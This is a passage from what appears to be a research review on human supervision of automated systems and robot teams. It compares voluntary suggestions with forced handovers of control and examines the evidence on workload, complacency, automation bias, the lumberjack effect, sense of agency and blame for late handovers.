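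The comparison also covers only the periods when the automation was running. If people accepted suggestions at convenient moments and declined the others, those periods would have been easier to begin with. Choosing a good moment is one way a suggestion is supposed to help, but it means the result doesn't isolate the effect of having to decide.

### Pilots with and without a say

In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) tested both policies on 24 US Army aviators with an average of about 2,600 flight hours. In a desktop simulation, each pilot did four jobs at once: pressing a button when a light came on, retuning a radio when a message was for them, holding a drifting circle on a target, and keeping two fuel tanks near a set level. A program could take over any of these jobs and do it at about a beginner's level or slightly better.

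The program based its decisions on a model of workload and took no measurements from the pilots. The researchers had scored the workload of every combination of tasks in advance. The program had the script of upcoming events, so it could calculate the score five seconds ahead. When the score rose above an upper limit, the program chose the job whose removal would help most. When the score fell below a lower limit, it chose a job to give back.

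In the voluntary sessions, a switch on the screen turned red to suggest automating a job, or green to suggest taking one back, and the pilot decided. In the forced sessions, the program made both kinds of change itself, and the pilot could not reverse them. The forced handovers to the pilot came when the pilot had too little to do, whereas robot 5's would come when the supervisor was busy. Vogl and colleagues don't report results for handovers and automation separately, so any harm from the handovers could be hidden in the averages.

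The researchers also varied the display. The detailed version had a panel with the model's estimate of the pilot's workload, the limits at which the program would act, and some controls for adjusting the program's decisions. The sparse version had only the switches. Neither showed how reliable the automation was, so the results may not apply to a display of trust estimates.

Each pilot did one ten-minute session with each combination of switch and display. From time to time the simulation froze, and the pilots answered questions that tested their awareness. The table gives the averages across the two displays.

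| Measure | Voluntary switches | Forced switches | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload after the session (NASA-TLX, 0–100) | 60.8 | 61.6 | No |
| Workload rated every 30 seconds (1–10) | 5.1 | 5.5 | No |
| Score on the radio task (0–100) | 69 | 44 | Yes |
| Awareness of the current state (0–1) | 0.56 | 0.64 | Yes |
| Understanding of the situation (0–1) | 0.84 | 0.64 | Yes |
| Prediction of what comes next (0–1) | 0.45 | 0.47 | No |
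| Rated trust in the automation's performance (1–7) | 4.2 | 4.0 | No |
| Share of gaze on the fuel task while it was automatic | 13% | 26% | Yes |

The pilots did not rate either policy as harder work. A combined analysis of ten workload measures, including task scores, pupil size and heartbeat, also found no significant effect of the type of switch (p = 0.205). The forced program succeeded by its own model, because it kept its workload score within a narrow range, while the score varied widely from pilot to pilot in the voluntary sessions. The pilots, however, did not notice any relief from this.

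The radio scores are the strongest evidence for letting pilots decide. A switch halfway through a message could easily spoil the response, though the researchers didn't test this explanation. In the van, the equivalent would be a forced switch just as the supervisor was about to zoom in on the possible hand.

The effect on awareness is less clear than the combined result (p < 0.001) suggests. Pilots understood the situation better with voluntary switches, but they were more aware of its current state with forced ones. One of the questions about understanding asked which tasks had been automatic during the last round. Pilots who had flipped the switches themselves would remember this better, whether or not they understood the rest of the situation better. This narrow kind of awareness still matters, because a supervisor who forgets which robots are driving themselves could make a serious mistake.

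The combined measure of trust also favoured voluntary switches (p = 0.002). But the pilots' trust ratings did not differ significantly, and after the researchers corrected for the number of tests, the only significant difference was in the share of gaze on the fuel task (p = 0.049). Vogl and colleagues interpret the extra looking in the forced sessions as distrust. The pilots may also have been reorienting themselves, since they had not made the switch and had to check whether the task was theirs.

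The researchers' conclusion that the detailed display raised workload is harder to accept. The displays differed significantly on the combined workload measure (p = 0.002), but only two of the ten measures differed significantly on their own, and both of those averaged better with the detailed display. Multitasking efficiency was about 0.80 with the detailed display and 0.63 with the sparse one, and the scores for responding to lights were 67 and 65. The average NASA-TLX score was about 61 with both displays.

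The text and the averages also conflict over awareness. According to the text, pilots predicted events better with the sparse display, but the averages are 0.63 for the detailed display and 0.29 for the sparse one. Either the averages or the conclusions must be reversed. The researchers recommend sparse displays with voluntary switches. Their results give some support for voluntary switches, but this experiment isn't a good enough reason to remove information from a screen.

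### Who starts the switch

A person who regains control of a moving robot has more to catch up on. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, had 16 people take a simulated robot through an arena and back. They could steer it with a joypad or click on a destination and let it drive itself. Artificial noise disturbed the robot's sensors in one part of the arena, and the driver had to solve puzzles about rotated shapes in another.

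Software could also switch between the two ways of driving. It compared the robot's speed towards its goal with the speed that an ideal route planner would choose, and smoothed the shortfall so that a brief slowdown would not trigger a switch:

new average = 0.06 × latest shortfall + 0.94 × previous average

If the shortfall jumps from zero to 0.1 metres per second and stays there, the average passes 0.07 after 20 updates. An early version switched control whenever the average passed 0.07, but in a pilot test it switched too often to be practical. The final version used less rigid limits and did not switch while the robot was reversing, because the driver was probably getting it out of a tight spot.

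Each participant tried two arrangements. In one, called mixed initiative, both the driver and the software could switch control. In the other, only the software could. Workload was lower when only the software could switch (28.9 on the NASA-TLX, compared with 33.2), though the difference was borderline (p = 0.05). But participants finished significantly sooner with mixed initiative, in 374 seconds instead of 392.

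The same people had driven the course seven months earlier, when only they could switch, with a workload of 43.6 and a time of 419 seconds. They had had more practice by the time they tried the software, which weakens what would otherwise look like strong evidence for giving it some authority.

With mixed initiative, the software made only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches in an average run, so some of the relief may have come from knowing that it *could* step in. Several people said they trusted it to take over, and one said that even a completely neglected robot would at least do something useful.

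The advantage disappeared when 12 people drove a real robot around an office building, looking for stuffed animals that represented casualties. Workload averaged 25.9 when only the driver could switch and 29.9 with mixed initiative, and times averaged 328 and 350 seconds, but neither difference was significant.

Chiou and colleagues blame a "conflict for control". Some drivers moved closer to a hazard sign to read it. The software tracked progress only toward the original destination, so it switched the robot to automatic when that progress stopped. The drivers then switched it back. Mixed-initiative runs averaged 15.1 switches, compared with 9.1 when only the driver could switch. The software made 3.4 of the 15.1, and many of the other extra switches may have been drivers reversing those. Runs in which the software switched more often also took longer, although it may have intervened more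 for drivers who were already slow.

The same thing could happen in the van. If the supervisor steered robot 2 towards the shape in its picture, a program that measured progress along the planned route could take control from her just before she found out whether the shape was a hand. The imposed switch would then override her decision and make her reorient herself twice.

*Evaluating Variable Autonomy for a Teleoperated Navigation Task in a Habituated Environment* (2025) found a similar trade-off in a simulated office. People either steered a robot or monitored it while doing a second task, and either they or the robot started the switches. When the robot started them, people worked more efficiently and reported a lower workload than when they started the switches themselves, but they felt less aware of the situation. Awareness was self-reported, and someone who has just chosen to take control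 may feel well informed without being so. The freeze-and-ask method that Vogl and colleagues used would be a better check.

A warning before an imposed switch can give people time to prepare. Nam, Li and colleagues tested an escalation much like the one proposed for robot 5 in *Trust of Humans in Supervisory Control of Swarm Robots*. Twenty people searched for 100 hidden targets with a swarm of 32 simulated robots, which either followed the person's headings or chose their own. An alert appeared if the swarm had found three or fewer targets in the last 15 seconds. After ten more seconds of poor results, the system recommended switching to the other method and started a ten-second countdown. If the person did nothing, the system made the switch, but the person could still switch back.

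Workload was significantly lower when the swarm always chose its own headings than under fully manual control or the escalation. Nam and colleagues report that the escalation did not raise workload above that of fully manual control, so people apparently coped with the alerts and countdowns. It didn't lower workload to the automatic level either, though the swarm chose its own headings 38% of the time.

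People found an average of 74.3 targets by hand, 66.4 with the escalation and 55.6 when the swarm searched alone. If switching had no effect of its own, people who searched 62% by hand and 38% automatically should have found about 0.62 × 74.3 + 0.38 × 55.6 = 67.2 targets. This rough estimate suggests that the switches themselves reduced the total by about one target. They also brought no benefit, because a switch to automatic searching usually gave the work to the weaker searcher. Similarly, a supervisor would gain little from a smooth handover if she steered robot 5 worse than its own software did.

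Many switches happened only when the countdown ran out. On average, people made 6.5 switches themselves and the system made 5.1. Nam and colleagues also report that people followed 99% of the recommendations, which fits these numbers only if letting the countdown run out counts as following. People who let it run out may have agreed with the system, or they may have been too busy to object. The difference matters a good deal for workload, because someone who lets the countdown finish on purpose has ten seconds to get ready that someone who misses it does not.

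Practice may make it easier to share control with software. *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (Chiou, McCabe and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which ten people drove a simulated robot with mixed initiative and ten others made all the switches themselves. Everyone did the same task five times. Trust did not differ significantly between the groups, but it rose significantly over the five runs only with mixed initiative, from 4.6 to 4.9 out of 5. People's sense that they and the robot understood each other rose too, from 4.15 to 4.8.

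In the mixed-initiative group, those who reported the best understanding also switched less often and finished sooner. Among those who made every switch themselves, the less confident reported a higher workload, but the mixed-initiative group showed no such link. With ten people per group and so many possible correlations, some of these patterns could be due to chance. If they hold up, a program that can act for the supervisor might reduce workload more for less confident supervisors than for confident ones.

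Combining experiments has not answered this question, though it should help with small samples like these. Johnson pooled 35 studies and found that adaptive automation lowered workload by about half a standard deviation (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.75). But the comparison was with manual control or fixed automation. The adaptive systems included some that people switched and some that switched themselves, and Johnson gives no separate workload figures for the two kinds. The reference list also omits some of the workload studies cited in the text, so the result would be hard to check. Johnson recommends a compromise in which the system can make a change and the person can quickly override it, but the pooled figures don't show whether this creates less workload than a suggestion.

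### The minutes after a switch

Most of these experiments measured workload with one questionnaire at the end of a session, which could hide a short burst of effort after each switch. If an imposed switch added 30 points to someone's workload for 15 seconds and happened four times in ten minutes, the session average would rise by only three points, which a study with 24 people could easily fail to detect. The supervisor could still overlook something important during one of those bursts.

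*Model-Based Assessment of Adaptive Automation's Unintended Consequences* (Rowan, 2023) reports three studies, each with 40 people doing several simulated tasks at once. Workload stayed raised after a task switched between manual and automatic control. Rowan argues that designers need to include this leftover workload in their models, which otherwise show workload returning to normal as soon as the switch is complete.

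Workload left over from one switch can add to that of the next when switches come close together. Suppose a switch raises the supervisor's workload by 20 points and the increase halves every ten seconds. If a second switch comes ten seconds after the first, 10 of those points remain, and the total increase reaches 30. If it comes after 30 seconds, the total is 22.5. A program that moved her straight from robot 5 to robot 4 would therefore raise her workload more than one that let her recover first, even if both rescues were equally difficult.

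A program triggered by workload could also set off a chain of switches. If it gives the supervisor control of a robot, her workload rises, so the program takes another robot away from her to compensate, which raises her workload again. A minimum gap between switches would help break the chain. The software on the real office robot already had a pause of a couple of seconds after each switch, but its conflicts with the drivers seemed to last longer than that, so the pause was too short to prevent them.

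Taking over robot 5 also involves at least two switches, because the supervisor has to return to robot 2 afterwards. She may need to find the picture again, remember which part she had checked, and see whether anything has changed. A program that counts her as free the moment she lets go of robot 5's joystick would send the next suggestion while she was still doing this.

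## Does advice breed complacency, and does forced control cure it?

A program that reliably picks out failing robots reduces the supervisor's workload partly because she no longer has to look for them herself. When the program is wrong, that relief can lead her to miss a problem it hasn't reported (complacency) or to follow its wrong advice (automation bias). Gao, Clare and colleagues (2013), in *Modeling the Impact of Operator Trust*, describe automation bias as accepting a computer's answer as correct and ignoring or never looking for evidence against it.

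| Support | How complacency could arise | How automation bias could arise |
|---|---|---|
| Status display | Robot 4's bar looks healthy, so she doesn't open its camera and misses that it is going in circles | A faulty sensor shrinks robot 3's bar, and she takes over although its path is clear |
| Suggestion | No message has arrived, so she assumes that every robot is fine | A message names robot 3, and she accepts without looking |
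| Forced handover | She waits for the system to give her whichever robot needs her | The system gives her robot 3 by mistake, and she keeps steering it instead of giving it back |

The option to refuse advice protects the supervisor from automation bias if she checks before accepting. It doesn't protect her from complacency, because when the program misses a failure, it sends no advice for her to refuse. When the program forces a handover, she can't prevent a wrong switch, so automation bias affects only how long she stays at the controls.

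People seem to let more mistakes through when a machine has more authority. In the drone experiment by Rebensky and colleagues, participants left the most wrong labels uncorrected when the drones filed the labels themselves. Unreliable automation can be worse than none. Stasch and Mack (2025), in *When automation fails*, cite a study by Metzger and Parasuraman in which people using an air-traffic simulator were more likely to detect a conflict manually than with unreliable automation. They also cite evidence that imperfect automation can still help, particularly if it is right more than 80% of the time.

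### Why steady automation gets less checking

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the founding experiments on complacency. Forty people used a desktop flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions, steering and managing fuel by hand while software monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. The software caught a constant share of faults for some participants, while for others the share alternated between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant software were substantially worse than the others at catching the faults it missed.

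*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the procedure in detail for 24 people. Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults, of which the software detected 14 (87.5%) at its high setting and 9 (56.25%) at its low setting. When the software missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice the drifting pointer and press a key. People whose software varied in reliability detected more than 80% of the faults it missed after the fourth block, while the detection rate of those whose software had constant reliability stayed low.

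The steady software's reliability made no significant difference. People were apparently as complacent when it caught 56.25% of faults, leaving them seven to catch in each block, as when it caught 87.5% and left them two. The researchers' explanation is that people form a fixed opinion of a device early on if it keeps behaving the same way. Later experiments with highly reliable systems have had mixed results, and in some, people checked less as reliability rose.

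This does not justify making a program erratic on purpose. The alternating software missed an average of 4.5 faults per block, so if people caught 80% of those, 0.9 per block went undetected. Steady software at the high setting missed only 2, so fewer faults would go undetected with it if people caught more than 55% of them.

Complacency also depended on having something else to do. When watching the gauges was the only task, people were very efficient at catching the faults the software missed, however reliable it was. The researchers told participants to focus on steering and fuel because software would handle the gauges, although they also warned that it would miss some faults. Some of what looks like complacency may therefore have been people following instructions. The supervisor in the van is in a similar position, since examining robot 2's picture is part of her job.

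For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the software off to imitate a total failure. People who had worked with steady software then caught more faults than before, but still fewer than the other group. Having the task back seemed to revive their attention.

### Ten minutes of manual control

A designer could give people the task back before anything fails. Parasuraman and colleagues tested this in their 1996 experiment, in which software returned the engine task to some participants for ten minutes. During the first 40 minutes, all the groups caught few of the software's failures. In the 40 minutes after the manual period, both groups that had done the task themselves caught significantly more.

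This is the best evidence for making a supervisor take control periodically as an exercise. The participants didn't choose when to take over, a comparison group used the software throughout, and the benefit lasted after the software took the task back. The benefit appeared both when everyone was given the task on a fixed schedule and when only people who monitored poorly were given it. Giving it only to poor monitors would cause fewer interruptions, but in the van the program would need to detect which failures the supervisor had overlooked, and it may have missed them too.

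The experiment does not show that a person should receive control during a failure. The software didn't have to be failing when it returned the gauges, and people had ten minutes to settle in. Watching gauges in a familiar corner of the screen is much easier than steering a sliding robot from a new camera view. More importantly, the exercise improved people's response to later failures. A forced handover of robot 5 might make the supervisor more likely to notice robot 4 drifting ten minutes later, but this improvement would not keep robot 5 off the ramp.

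The experiment also doesn't show that the exercise has to be compulsory. No group was invited to practise or simply reminded to check the gauges, and either might have worked as well.

Planned exercises don't seem to do much harm. In another experiment in the 1992 report, people did three tasks by hand for ten minutes, had one of them automated for ten, and then took it back for ten, repeating the cycle four times. Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant loss of performance when people took the task back. But each task had only six people, so a small loss could easily have been missed. The automated tasks contained small deliberate deviations. People later reported noticing 50% of these when the software was steering, 40% when it was watching the gauges and 25% when it was managing fuel. This suggests they watched the automation only loosely, even when they knew they would soon have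 the task back.

The exercises might not need to last ten minutes. *Effect Of Repeated Function Allocation And Reliability On Automation Induced Monitoring Inefficiency* examined repeated five-minute returns to manual control, separated by about 20 minutes of automation. In the van, that schedule would take up 12 minutes of every hour. The supervisor could use that time to drive a robot on safe ground, and the program could postpone the exercise whenever she had an unchecked picture of a possible casualty.

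### When the automation stops working

Regular practice matters most if people who rely heavily on automation cope badly without it. A meta-analysis of 18 experiments tested whether people cope worse without automation when it had been doing more of the work. It ranked the systems in each experiment by degree of automation. A system ranked higher if it did more at the same stage of a task or went on to a later stage. The stages, in order, were gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out.

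For each experiment, the researchers then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order). With three systems, there are three pairs. If the more automated system performs better in two pairs and worse in one, tau is (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33.

| Outcome | Number of experiments | Average tau with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 |
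| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Reported workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

People with more automation therefore tended to perform better in normal operation and worse after a breakdown. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall further. The workload result narrowly missed statistical significance, and the situation awareness result only just reached it. The method treated all significant differences alike, so the averages measure how consistent the pattern is, not how much performance people lose.

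The pattern was much stronger in the six experiments comparing automation that only analysed information with automation that also chose or recommended an action. This difference corresponds to the step from a status display to a suggestion on the ladder of support. The average tau in these experiments was 0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. However, only two of the six appear to have measured performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 is weak support for a general rule against suggestions.

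The meta-analysis has even less bearing on forced handover. It ranked systems by how much the machine did, whereas a forced handover gives the person more to do. In the van, the program automates the choice of robot. If it broke down, the supervisor would still be practiced at steering, but she might have lost the habit of comparing six robots to decide which one to help.

Other researchers dispute that the lumberjack effect applies to real work. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested its predictions with expert operators doing realistic tasks in a full-scale nuclear simulator and did not find the predicted trade-off. Of the 18 earlier experiments, 14 used students as participants. Jamieson and Skraaning also argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and are essentially unpredictable, so designers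 shouldn't expect to deduce from those experiments how people will perform in complex systems.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, accept that the nuclear experiment found no effect of the degree of automation, but argue that it did not properly test the lumberjack effect. Later exchanges have partly concerned what should count as an automation failure. In many laboratory experiments, the automation stops. Robot 5's failure is less obvious because the robot keeps moving and reports no fault, so a supervisor who copes well with a complete breakdown might still miss it.

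Keeping the final decision may help people stay alert. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (Hancock, 2013), 12 professional pilots flew a simulator while watching lights and gauges and attacking ground targets. With full automation, the computer found each target and fired. With partial automation, it found and identified the target, but the pilot decided whether to fire. Pilots responded faster to the lights and gauges with partial automation, even though they had more to do. This favours asking for consent over acting without it. But before the fully automated run, the pilots learned that they would have to report how many targets the computer had destroyed correctly, and keeping count may have slowed them down.

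Being ready to take over one machine can also mean neglecting others. In the experiment by Stasch and Mack, 48 people kept a cursor on target while watching gauges, answering radio calls and managing fuel. In one condition, the software that controlled the cursor failed half the time. The researchers told people either to prioritize the cursor or to treat all the tasks equally, and scored them on how often their eyes moved between tasks. People who prioritized the cursor steered slightly more accurately in the first two seconds after a failure. But across the whole experiment they caught fewer gauge problems (an average of 4.7, compared with 5.4) and fewer radio calls (1.4, compared with 1.7). A supervisor could prepare for a sudden handover of robot 5 by watching it closely, but she can't watch all six robots that closely.

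### Supervisors who rarely step in

Gao, Clare and colleagues looked for signs of excessive trust in a team of robots. They analysed 144 individual sessions from the experiment in which pairs of people searched for victims with 24 robots. In interviews, many participants complained that the robots, which planned their own routes, kept returning to places they had already searched and left others unexplored.

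The researchers counted how often each person steered a robot, averaged over five-minute periods, and grouped sessions with similar patterns. After they dropped seven unusual sessions, three groups remained, with low, medium and high rates of steering. People in the low group found significantly fewer victims than the others. The high group did no better than the medium group and felt more time pressure, although overall workload did not differ significantly.

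The result fits the idea that people who trusted a poor route planner too much didn't take control when they should have. Gao and colleagues also built a simulation in which people steered more as their trust fell. It reproduced the average number of victims found in each group to within 2.3%, but the researchers inferred trust from behaviour and chose its starting levels to fit the data.

Practice could also explain the pattern. People spent more time steering in later sessions and also got better at the task from one session to the next, so the low group may have included many first sessions, in which people would have found fewer victims anyway. Skill could explain it too, if people who steered badly found few victims and learned to leave the robots alone.

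If excessive trust was the cause, extra handovers might help people who rarely step in. Imposing them on everyone would be harder to justify, because the people who steered most had more time pressure and no better results.

### Will she stop looking if she expects a summons?

Forced handover could make complacency worse. A supervisor who expects the system to put her in control of any failing robot has little reason to look for failures herself, but the system will not hand her control when it misses a failure.

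Suppose the system flags 95% of failures, and the supervisor finds half of the rest. Out of 1,000 failures, the system misses 50 and she finds 25 of them, so 25 (2.5%) go unseen. If she stops looking, all 50 (5%) do. In general,

share of failures unseen = (1 − share the system flags) × (1 − share of the rest that she finds)

A supervisor's checking can matter as much as a substantial technical improvement. If a system flags 90% of failures and the supervisor finds half of the rest, 5% go unseen. Upgrading the system to flag 95% would not reduce that share if it led her to stop checking.

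However, the supervisor also has to respond to flagged failures. Suppose she keeps looking when the system only makes suggestions, but misses one suggestion in ten. Then 95 flagged failures and the 25 unseen ones get no help, a total of 120. With forced handovers she responds to every flagged failure, so even if she stops looking, only 50 get no help. On these figures, forcing is worse only if she misses fewer than about 2.6% of suggestions (25 out of 950), or if an unseen failure does more than 3.8 times as much damage as an unanswered flagged one. The second condition is plausible, because the failures that a program misses may be unfamiliar ones that nobody has planned for. The comparison also assumes that every forced handover succeeds.

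Suggestions can also lead a supervisor to check less, which weakens the objection to forcing in particular. In the experiment by Chien, Lin and colleagues, students who could see every alarm were not forced to switch robots, but when the alarms were reliable they almost never turned to the cameras after a repair. Many people who had the warning icons tested by Bahodi and colleagues also monitored less.

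Drivers who supervise partly automated cars may do the same, though the evidence is mixed. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, note that some studies found drivers glanced away from the road markedly more when the automation was on. However, Vogl and colleagues recorded people looking more at an automated task in forced sessions, which could mean that an imposed switch makes people more watchful, at least while they don't trust it.

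None of these experiments tested whether supervisors catch more of the failures the system misses under forced handovers or under suggestions. Ordinary operation would be slow to provide the evidence. If a supervisor encounters 40 failures in a shift and the system flags 95% of them, she gets only about two chances to find one herself. Designers could plant harmless test failures that the system doesn't report, such as a robot driving in circles on safe ground, and compare how many of them supervisors find under each policy. Supervisors who knew about the tests would also have a reason to keep checking the cameras.

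## Agency, acceptance and responsibility when the choice is overridden

Suppose the system forces the supervisor to drive robot 5 with five seconds left, and the robot slides down the ramp anyway. She may feel that she caused the fall because she was holding the joystick, even though she had no say in whether to take over. Her employer may blame her, although nobody could have saved the robot in five seconds.

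The example involves the supervisor's sense of agency (the feeling of causing an outcome), her power to choose, and her fair share of responsibility for the result. These are separate, and a forced handover can take away one and leave the others. If she deliberately lets a countdown run out, she has used her power to choose, though she may hardly feel that she made the switch. So evidence that people feel less in control doesn't show that they have lost a real choice, or that blaming them would be unfair.

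### Measuring the feeling of control

The simplest way to measure sense of agency is to ask people how much they felt they caused something. Researchers also measure it indirectly by asking people to estimate the time between an action and its effect. People tend to underestimate this gap when they act voluntarily, which psychologists call intentional binding. If a light comes on 1.5 seconds after a button press, someone who chose to press might judge the gap to be 1.3 seconds. A longer estimate would suggest a weaker sense of agency.

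*Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2012) used both methods in a flight simulator. Thirteen people supervised an aircraft that sometimes had to turn to avoid another. The simulator always detected the conflict, but the division of the remaining work varied.

| Who chooses the new heading | Who enters it | Who presses the button to start the turn | Closest equivalent in the van |
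|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | Person | Alert |
| Computer | Person | Person | Suggestion |
| Computer | Computer | Person | Action with consent |
| Computer | Computer | Computer | Forced automation |

A message with the result came 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds after the turn started, and people estimated the delay. After each set of nine trials, they rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

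The ratings fell and the estimated delays grew longer with each step the computer took over. In three of the four conditions people pressed the same button, so the difference between those three came from the steps before the press. A supervisor who presses "accept" would therefore probably feel less like the cause of the switch than one who had picked robot 5 herself.

The time estimates are harder to interpret than the ratings. With full automation, people judged the delay from a green light because there was no button press. Automation also made no significant difference to estimates of the shortest delay. The two measures were strongly correlated within each person (−0.84 on average), but each correlation used only four points, and any two measures that change steadily with automation would be strongly correlated.

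Later research suggests that the time measure is less dependable than it seemed. Seghezzi, Parés-Pujolràs and Haggard (2025), in *Intentional binding decreases during learning*, call it widely used but debated. In their four experiments, binding weakened under certain conditions as people learned when to act, so a weaker effect might reflect practice rather than a loss of control. *Implicit and explicit sense of agency in individuals with obsessive-compulsive tendencies* describes recent work suggesting that binding reflects the feeling of agency only indirectly.

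Intentional binding may be least suitable as a measure for people working with machines. *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* reports that binding tracked the sense of agency when two people worked together, but not when a person worked with a computer. It also describes an earlier experiment in which leaders and followers showed similar binding, although the followers felt less responsible for the result. For the van, asking the supervisor directly would be safer.

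A forced handover also differs from everything Berberian and colleagues tested, because it gives the person more to do. Research on following orders is closer to a forced handover. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, a review, describes an experiment in which people felt less agency when ordered to act than when they chose freely, and the people giving the orders felt less agency too. In another experiment, people's sense of agency was weakest when they had only one option. The supervisor might therefore feel that the rescue wasn't really hers, even if she steered robot 5 entirely by hand.

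### Feeling less in control and doing worse

Berberian and colleagues did not report how well people performed, and left future research to test whether a stronger sense of agency improves performance. Two other experiments found that people can feel less agency or responsibility even when results improve.

In Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, 60 people used a joystick to keep a cursor at the centre of a moving bar. They weren't told that software reduced their errors by a set percentage. A 100-pixel error appeared as 67 pixels with 33% automation and 10 pixels with 90%.

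People felt more in control with 33% automation than with none. Between 66% and 90%, their sense of control did not differ significantly from that under manual control, and it was significantly lower only at 95% and above. Yet they rated the performance highest with full automation, when the joystick had no effect.

The 90% threshold is approximate, because each of the two experiments had only 30 people and participants' sense of control had apparently begun to decline before that point. But the result suggests that software could correct for robot 5's slipping tracks without making the supervisor feel she had lost control. It also shows that this feeling can be wrong, since someone whose software removes 90% of her errors may feel fully in charge while contributing little to the outcome.

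Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested an AI that limits a human supervisor's choices. They asked 274 people to oversee a delivery drone through ten critical situations. Each time, a sound signalled a handover, and ten seconds later six possible actions appeared. People had up to seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. Depending on the group, the AI left all six actions available, or only four, two or one. In the last situation, every action led to a crash.

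People with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash, saw a weaker link between their actions and the crash, and felt that they knew less. They also decided faster and more accurately. Groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly in how responsible they felt or how accurately they decided.

The accuracy result was almost guaranteed because the AI always left the correct action available in the nine situations that counted. People with one option were unlikely to err unless they rejected it, which they did about 3% of the time. *Give Me a Choice* (2024) also reports better accuracy and a lower task load when people had fewer choices, but warns that the benefits would be less clear with an AI that makes mistakes.

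These experiments link lower agency to a difference in how people felt, but not to worse performance. Lewis and colleagues suspected that robot switching involved a loss of volition, which could still do harm, but they did not measure it. An indifferent supervisor might also stop looking for the program's mistakes. These experiments could hardly detect that because their automation was so reliable.

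People's sense of control can matter even if performance doesn't suffer. In *Give Me a Choice*, people with two options felt more autonomy and found the task more meaningful than people with one. In the experiment by Crandall and colleagues, most participants liked it least when the computer chose the robot. Such dislike might not matter in a single mission, but it could make people leave the job or find ways to switch the program off. *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control* reported that a system's reliability affected both people's sense of control and how acceptable they found its help.

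### Blame for a late handover

A person who takes control just before a failure is the easiest one to blame for it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares this person to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure she had limited power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation.

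Elish's most relevant case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots flying without some of the usual computer protections. One pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the aircraft stalled. Much of the news coverage focused on the pilots' confusion, although Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors.

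Elish argues that the rules for certifying autopilots make this kind of blame likely. Under those rules, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the pilot then fails, the human is the only component that can have malfunctioned. A designer could treat forced handovers the same way, counting every switch to robot 5 as a success for the program and every fall afterwards as the supervisor's error.

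The argument has limits, which Elish partly acknowledges. Operators' mistakes do contribute to accidents. Operators also don't always take the blame. When the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the software. Since Elish chose a few famous accidents, they can't show how often people blame the wrong person.

Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, tested the idea more systematically. They asked 250 people to read about a car that drove itself for a long time, then required its driver to take over immediately. The driver failed to take over, and the car crashed. In different versions, the driver was attentive, distracted by the car's entertainment system, or daydreaming.

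On a 100-point scale, people assigned the driver about 65 points more responsibility than the car and 56 points more than its manufacturer. They recognised that distracted drivers were less able to avoid the crash, but did not blame them less. They also blamed daydreaming drivers about as much as those who had chosen to look at a screen.

Beckers and colleagues cite other studies in which people shifted the blame to the vehicle or manufacturer when the driver couldn't override the car. People may therefore blame a supervisor who is given a joystick, even if it arrives too late to be useful. Removing the joystick wouldn't always protect the supervisor, though. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) describes research in which people held occupants of fully automated vehicles responsible even when they had no direct control,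 partly because the occupants were expected to foresee the harm.

Supervisors may see their own responsibility very differently from how observers see it. The people with only one option in the drone experiment felt less responsible, whereas readers blamed drivers for crashes they could hardly have avoided. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a discussion of military teams, warns that operators who take the blame for a wider failure may suffer moral injury, a lasting harm from feeling unfairly held to account.

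### Ample warning and little warning

All the drivers in the study by Beckers and colleagues had to take over immediately, so the study doesn't show whether people would judge a driver differently after a long warning. Faas and colleagues give two conditions for moral responsibility that can help answer this question: the person's actions must have contributed to the outcome, and she must have understood the situation well enough.

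With five seconds' warning, the supervisor meets neither condition, because she needs 20 seconds to take over robot 5. A fall would also be weak evidence that she was careless. Suppose 10% of handovers go to careless supervisors, who always lose the robot, and the rest go to careful ones, who lose it 90% of the time. Careless supervisors would then account for 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9), or about 11%, of the falls, barely more than their 10% share of handovers.

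With 60 seconds' warning, a careful supervisor might lose the robot only 15% of the time. The share of falls explained by carelessness then rises to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.15), or about 43%. That is still less than half, but it would give an investigator much better reason to ask what the supervisor did wrong.

How much warning time is ample depends on the people and the task. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of driving research, recommends testing warning times set in proportion to how long drivers take to respond.

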